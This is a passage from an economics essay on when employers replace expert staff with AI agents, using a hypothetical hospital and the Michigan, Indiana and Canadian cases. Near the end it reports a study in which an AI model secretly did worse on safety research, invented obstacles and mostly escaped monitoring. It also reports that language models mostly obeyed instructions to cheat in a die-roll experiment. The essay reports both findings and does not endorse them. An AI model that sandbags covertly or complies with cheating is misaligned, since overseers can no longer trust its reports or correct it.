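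Suppose a hospital could replace the nurses on its advice line with an AI agent. The hospital would save $1.5 million a year in costs and gain another $1 million because its remaining nurses could demand less. But the agent would add a 2% chance each year of a disaster costing $200 million. The hospital would pay half of that, and patients would bear the rest.

| | Gain to the hospital | Its share of expected harm | Decision |
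|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $2.5 million | $2 million | Adopts |
| No leverage gain | $1.5 million | $2 million | Keeps the nurses |
| Hospital bears all the harm | $2.5 million | $4 million | Keeps the nurses |

When the hospital adopts the agent, it gains a net $500,000, the nurses lose $1 million, and the patients bear $2 million in expected harm, for a combined net loss of $2.5 million.

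At a 2% added risk, leverage changes the hospital's decision only if the hospital bears between 37.5% and 62.5% of the harm. Below that range, it would adopt the agent for the cost saving alone, and above it, it would reject the agent even with the leverage gain. Optimism can also lead the hospital to adopt the agent. If it wrongly believed the added risk was 1%, it would expect to bear $1 million in harm and would adopt the agent for the cost saving alone.

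Michigan's agency was well below that range. A false finding could bring it money because the penalty was up to four times the overpayment, and the agency paid little for its mistakes until years later. Those incentives are enough to explain the decision without leverage.

An employer may bear an especially small share of the harm from its AI when many firms contribute to the same risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners didn't want, which raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Each firm ignores its own effect on that chance when it decides how much AI to install, so together they can install too much. But in a version with two industries, Pinter constructs a case in which firms install too little in one of them. Whether firms install too much therefore depends on the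 details of the model, which doesn't cover workers' leverage.

### What the rule predicts

If the rule is right, employers are likely to deploy AI agents earliest where staff have leverage and outsiders bear the losses from the agents' errors. A bank that must refund every wrong payment is likely to deploy them later than an agency whose claimants bear the loss when it wrongly refuses a claim, even if staff have equal leverage at both.

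Employers will probably also cut human reviewers before testing is finished, because the saving doesn't begin until the reviewers leave. In the hospital example, a six-month test would delay a net gain of $250,000. If the test led to changes that removed a tenth of the risk over the following year, the hospital would save $200,000 and patients would gain another $200,000. The combined benefit of $400,000 would justify the delay, but the hospital would skip the test because its own share is less than the $250,000 it would put off.

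Organizations will probably also be slow to switch back once the experts have gone. Suppose the hospital launches the agent and then learns that the added risk is 4%. Its share of the expected harm is now $4 million a year, so it is losing $1.5 million a year. If the nurses are still there, it can go back to them at once. If rebuilding the team would cost $2 million, keeping the agent is cheaper as long as the hospital expects a fix within 16 months, which vendors of a fast-improving technology can nearly always promise.

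The older cases fit the last two predictions better than the first. Canada cut its pay advisers before Phoenix was ready, and the system's problems lasted a decade. Michigan turned off automatic fraud findings in 2015 but kept MiDAS. In 2020, during the pandemic, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, which froze payments for weeks or months, according to Bridge Michigan. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent. In late 2023 the agency was still replacing MiDAS with a $78 million system from Deloitte, according to its director (Dale 2023). Indiana ended its IBM contract much sooner, when its former caseworkers were still working in the call centers and could return to local offices. Commonwealth Bank reversed faster still because the 45 people it meant to dismiss had barely left.

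The predictions are partly based on these cases, so the cases can't really test them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is a fairer test, though there isn't much of it yet.

In February 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000. It also expanded an automated agent on its national phone line that year, and by July it was moving roughly 1,000 people from local offices to answer the phones. That resembles cutting staff before knowing how much work the software will take over. But the government was cutting staff in many agencies at the time, including ones with no such software.

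Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, planned a six-state program called WISeR for January 2026. Companies would use AI to help decide in advance whether certain treatments were justified, and would earn a share of the spending they prevented. Patients would bear much of the harm from a wrongful refusal, which fits half of the prediction about where AI arrives early. The other half doesn't fit, because Medicare had seldom required such approvals before and had no large staff of reviewers whose power AI could weaken. The rules also required a licensed clinician to make any refusal.

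Hospitals are a clear exception to the rule. Swedish hospitals ran a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women before relying on AI in breast screening. The rule predicts that hospitals would rush to automate radiologists' work, because radiologists are scarce and hard to replace, and patients bear the harm of missed cancers. Medicine has a tradition of trials, and the specialists whose work was at stake helped run this one.

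Experts can also lose skill while still on the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centers adopted it and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that switched off a faulty system would be left with doctors who were worse at finding these growths than before it adopted the AI.

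Employing people to review AI's work doesn't guarantee that they will review it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, pass it to AI and check the result, or pass it on unchecked. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she redoes every error she notices, she has to notice 38% of them to match her own success rate. But checking takes effort, and much of the harm from a missed error falls on her employer. The paper finds that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can determine whether she does all the work herself or hands it all to AI, so a manager watching for a gradual decline in care might not see one.

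### Losing the people who refuse

CSG, Michigan's consultant, noticed that agency staff were reluctant to call people frauds because they thought the punishment too harsh. This reluctance had protected claimants, but managers saw it as a fault in the process, and CSG recommended reversing that culture. It also proposed requiring a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the software, which would have discouraged disagreement even if the agency had kept examiners in charge.

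In one task from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and let it report for them. People seem to find it easier to ask a machine for a profitable result than to lie themselves.

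The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI language models. The instructions for the models weren't always more dishonest than those for humans. But when an instruction called for outright cheating, the models mostly complied, while the human agents mostly refused. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't end it.

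The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the stakes were small. People also obey bad orders at work, where they can lose their jobs for refusing. Still, the result suggests that replacing staff with agents can remove a check that was never in the staff's job descriptions, since a manager who wants more fraud findings, for example, no longer has to persuade several hundred examiners.

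*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a related reason for concern. A human operator knows that a reckless decision could end her career, and that knowledge influences what she decides. Engineers can correct or shut down an AI system after it does harm, but the system has no career to protect when it acts.

Employers may not get machines that always do as they are told. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed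 almost no difference.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model had expressed about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitoring mostly missed what happened, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

An employer that automates to escape withheld effort might therefore face it again in a form that is harder to see. Strikers stop work openly and say what would bring them back, but the model made no demands that could be settled, and a customer could easily have mistaken its poor results for a sign that the problem was hard. This evidence comes from one model doing one kind of work, and nobody has shown the same thing in a hospital or a benefits office. Still, it is a reason not to assume that employers can gain the leverage described in the rule without new risks to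 the quality of the work.

### Does the supplier gain the leverage?

An employer that replaces its staff with a supplier's agent depends on the supplier instead. In its response to a 2023 audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained that dependence on a vendor had made it harder to change its aging system when it needed to. The employer faces the same hold-up problem with a supplier as with workers, because the supplier can demand better terms once the staff have left and the records are in the supplier's format.

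If the hospital expected its supplier to raise prices by $600,000 a year after the nurses left, its net leverage gain would fall from $1 million to $400,000. Its total gain would be $1.9 million, less than the $2 million in harm it expects to bear, so it would keep the nurses. An employer that looked only at the first year's price would overlook the later increase.

AI suppliers may have less power than Michigan's vendor did. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and a customer can often switch between them without rebuilding everything. Switching is harder when a supplier has adapted the agent to the customer's procedures, or when a regulator has approved only that version. The customer also needs someone who can tell whether the new agent is better, and if it has dismissed all its experts, it may have to rely on the supplier's claims.

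Suppliers sometimes lose contract disputes. Indiana canceled its contract with IBM and fought the company in court for nine years. Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019) reports that the courts awarded the state $128 million in damages and credited IBM with nearly $50 million in unpaid fees. But most employers are less able than a state government to fight a supplier for that long.

### What would change the forecast

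**Liability** raises the employer's share of the harm if it comes soon enough. It came too late in Michigan, where claimants waited almost nine years for a settlement. The Michigan Supreme Court let their case go ahead in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), and the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that people whose constitutional rights the state violates can now usually sue it for money. In a separate federal case, judges excused two of the agency's supervisors from liability because no earlier ruling had clearly prohibited what they did, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

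Liability deters much less when payment is delayed. If the hospital discounts future costs at 7% a year, it values a dollar due in nine years at 54 cents today. Full liability for $4 million in expected harm would then count as only about $2.2 million in its decision, and it would adopt the agent after all.

IBM paid damages to the state of Indiana, not to the people who had lost their benefits. Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) summarizes a ruling that did help applicants, which found the state's denial notices unconstitutional because they didn't explain the reasons. The court required fair notice but declined to order the state to provide caseworkers.

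Contracts can also make a supplier share the harm. IBM had agreed to performance standards, and Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016) reports that Indiana's highest court eventually held that IBM had missed enough of them to break the contract. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can’t collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules* reports that a trial judge had blamed both sides, saying the state had inserted an "untested theoretical experiment" into its welfare system. But penalties can backfire if they reward the wrong thing. For example, a standard that counts only how quickly staff close cases gives them a reason to deny them.

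**Trials beside existing staff** can pay even for a selfish employer. Suppose the hospital thinks the agent is equally likely to add no risk or a 4% risk. If it replaces the nurses immediately and can't reverse the decision, it gains an average of $500,000 a year. If it runs a trial first and learns the risk, it can adopt the agent if there is no added risk, for a gain of $2.5 million a year, and keep the nurses otherwise. That averages $1.25 million, so the trial's result is worth up to $750,000 a year. The result is worth nothing if the hospital has already dismissed the nurses and can't afford to rebuild the team.

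A short trial probably won't catch a disaster that happens once in 25 years, so it has to measure the smaller, more frequent errors that could lead to one, especially in unusual cases. The results also have to be able to stop the rollout. Indiana's staged rollout was nearly an ideal trial, but the state used the stages as a schedule rather than a test of whether to continue.

**Consulting workers** brings out errors that managers don't see. Staff warnings ended Michigan's automatic findings, and the agency might have spared thousands of people if it had asked staff sooner. But workers may condemn a good system that threatens their jobs. A trial also helps here, because both sides can look at the same results. An agreement that nobody will lose pay because of the trial would make honest answers more likely, but it would also remove much of the leverage the employer stood to gain.

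Better agents reduce the added risk. Once it falls below 1.5%, the hospital will adopt the agent for the cost saving alone, but the saving doesn't outweigh the total expected harm until the risk falls below 0.75%. Between those figures, the hospital would deploy the agent before doing so was in the public interest, even if its nurses had no leverage. Huang and colleagues also found that better AI can reduce the quality of some people's work, because they stop checking its output.

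Pinter found that if every firm spends more on verifying its agents' work, higher wages can cancel out part of the benefit, although moving some money from AI capacity to verification can still help. DeBardeleben recommends that the system that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. A second agent could do some of that work cheaply, but it might miss the same errors if it came from the same supplier.

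### When waiting costs lives

The same rule can also lead an employer to reject a safer agent. Suppose an agent would cost the hospital $1.2 million a year more than its nurses but cut the chance of the $200 million disaster by one percentage point, avoiding $2 million in expected harm. The hospital bears only half of the harm, so it counts only $1 million of that benefit and turns the agent down. Patients are less safe while the hospital waits, and a law that punished only deployment would make it wait longer.

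The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that such gains can be real. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported that radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and that false alarms didn't increase. Fewer cancers also appeared between screenings, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the trial hasn't shown how many lives earlier detection will save.

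The trial began enrolling women in 2021, so hospitals that waited for the full results waited almost five years. Doctors had good reason to wait, since the AI might have done worse. But if it prevents deaths, some women died because of the delay. Five years is too long to test an AI agent whose supplier replaces it every few months. For those agents, employers would need shorter trials, and experienced staff would still need to check a sample of cases after each new version.

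In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan. The AI decided which scans needed a second reading and marked suspicious areas, and in early results it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The hospitals could have gone back within a day to having two radiologists read every scan.
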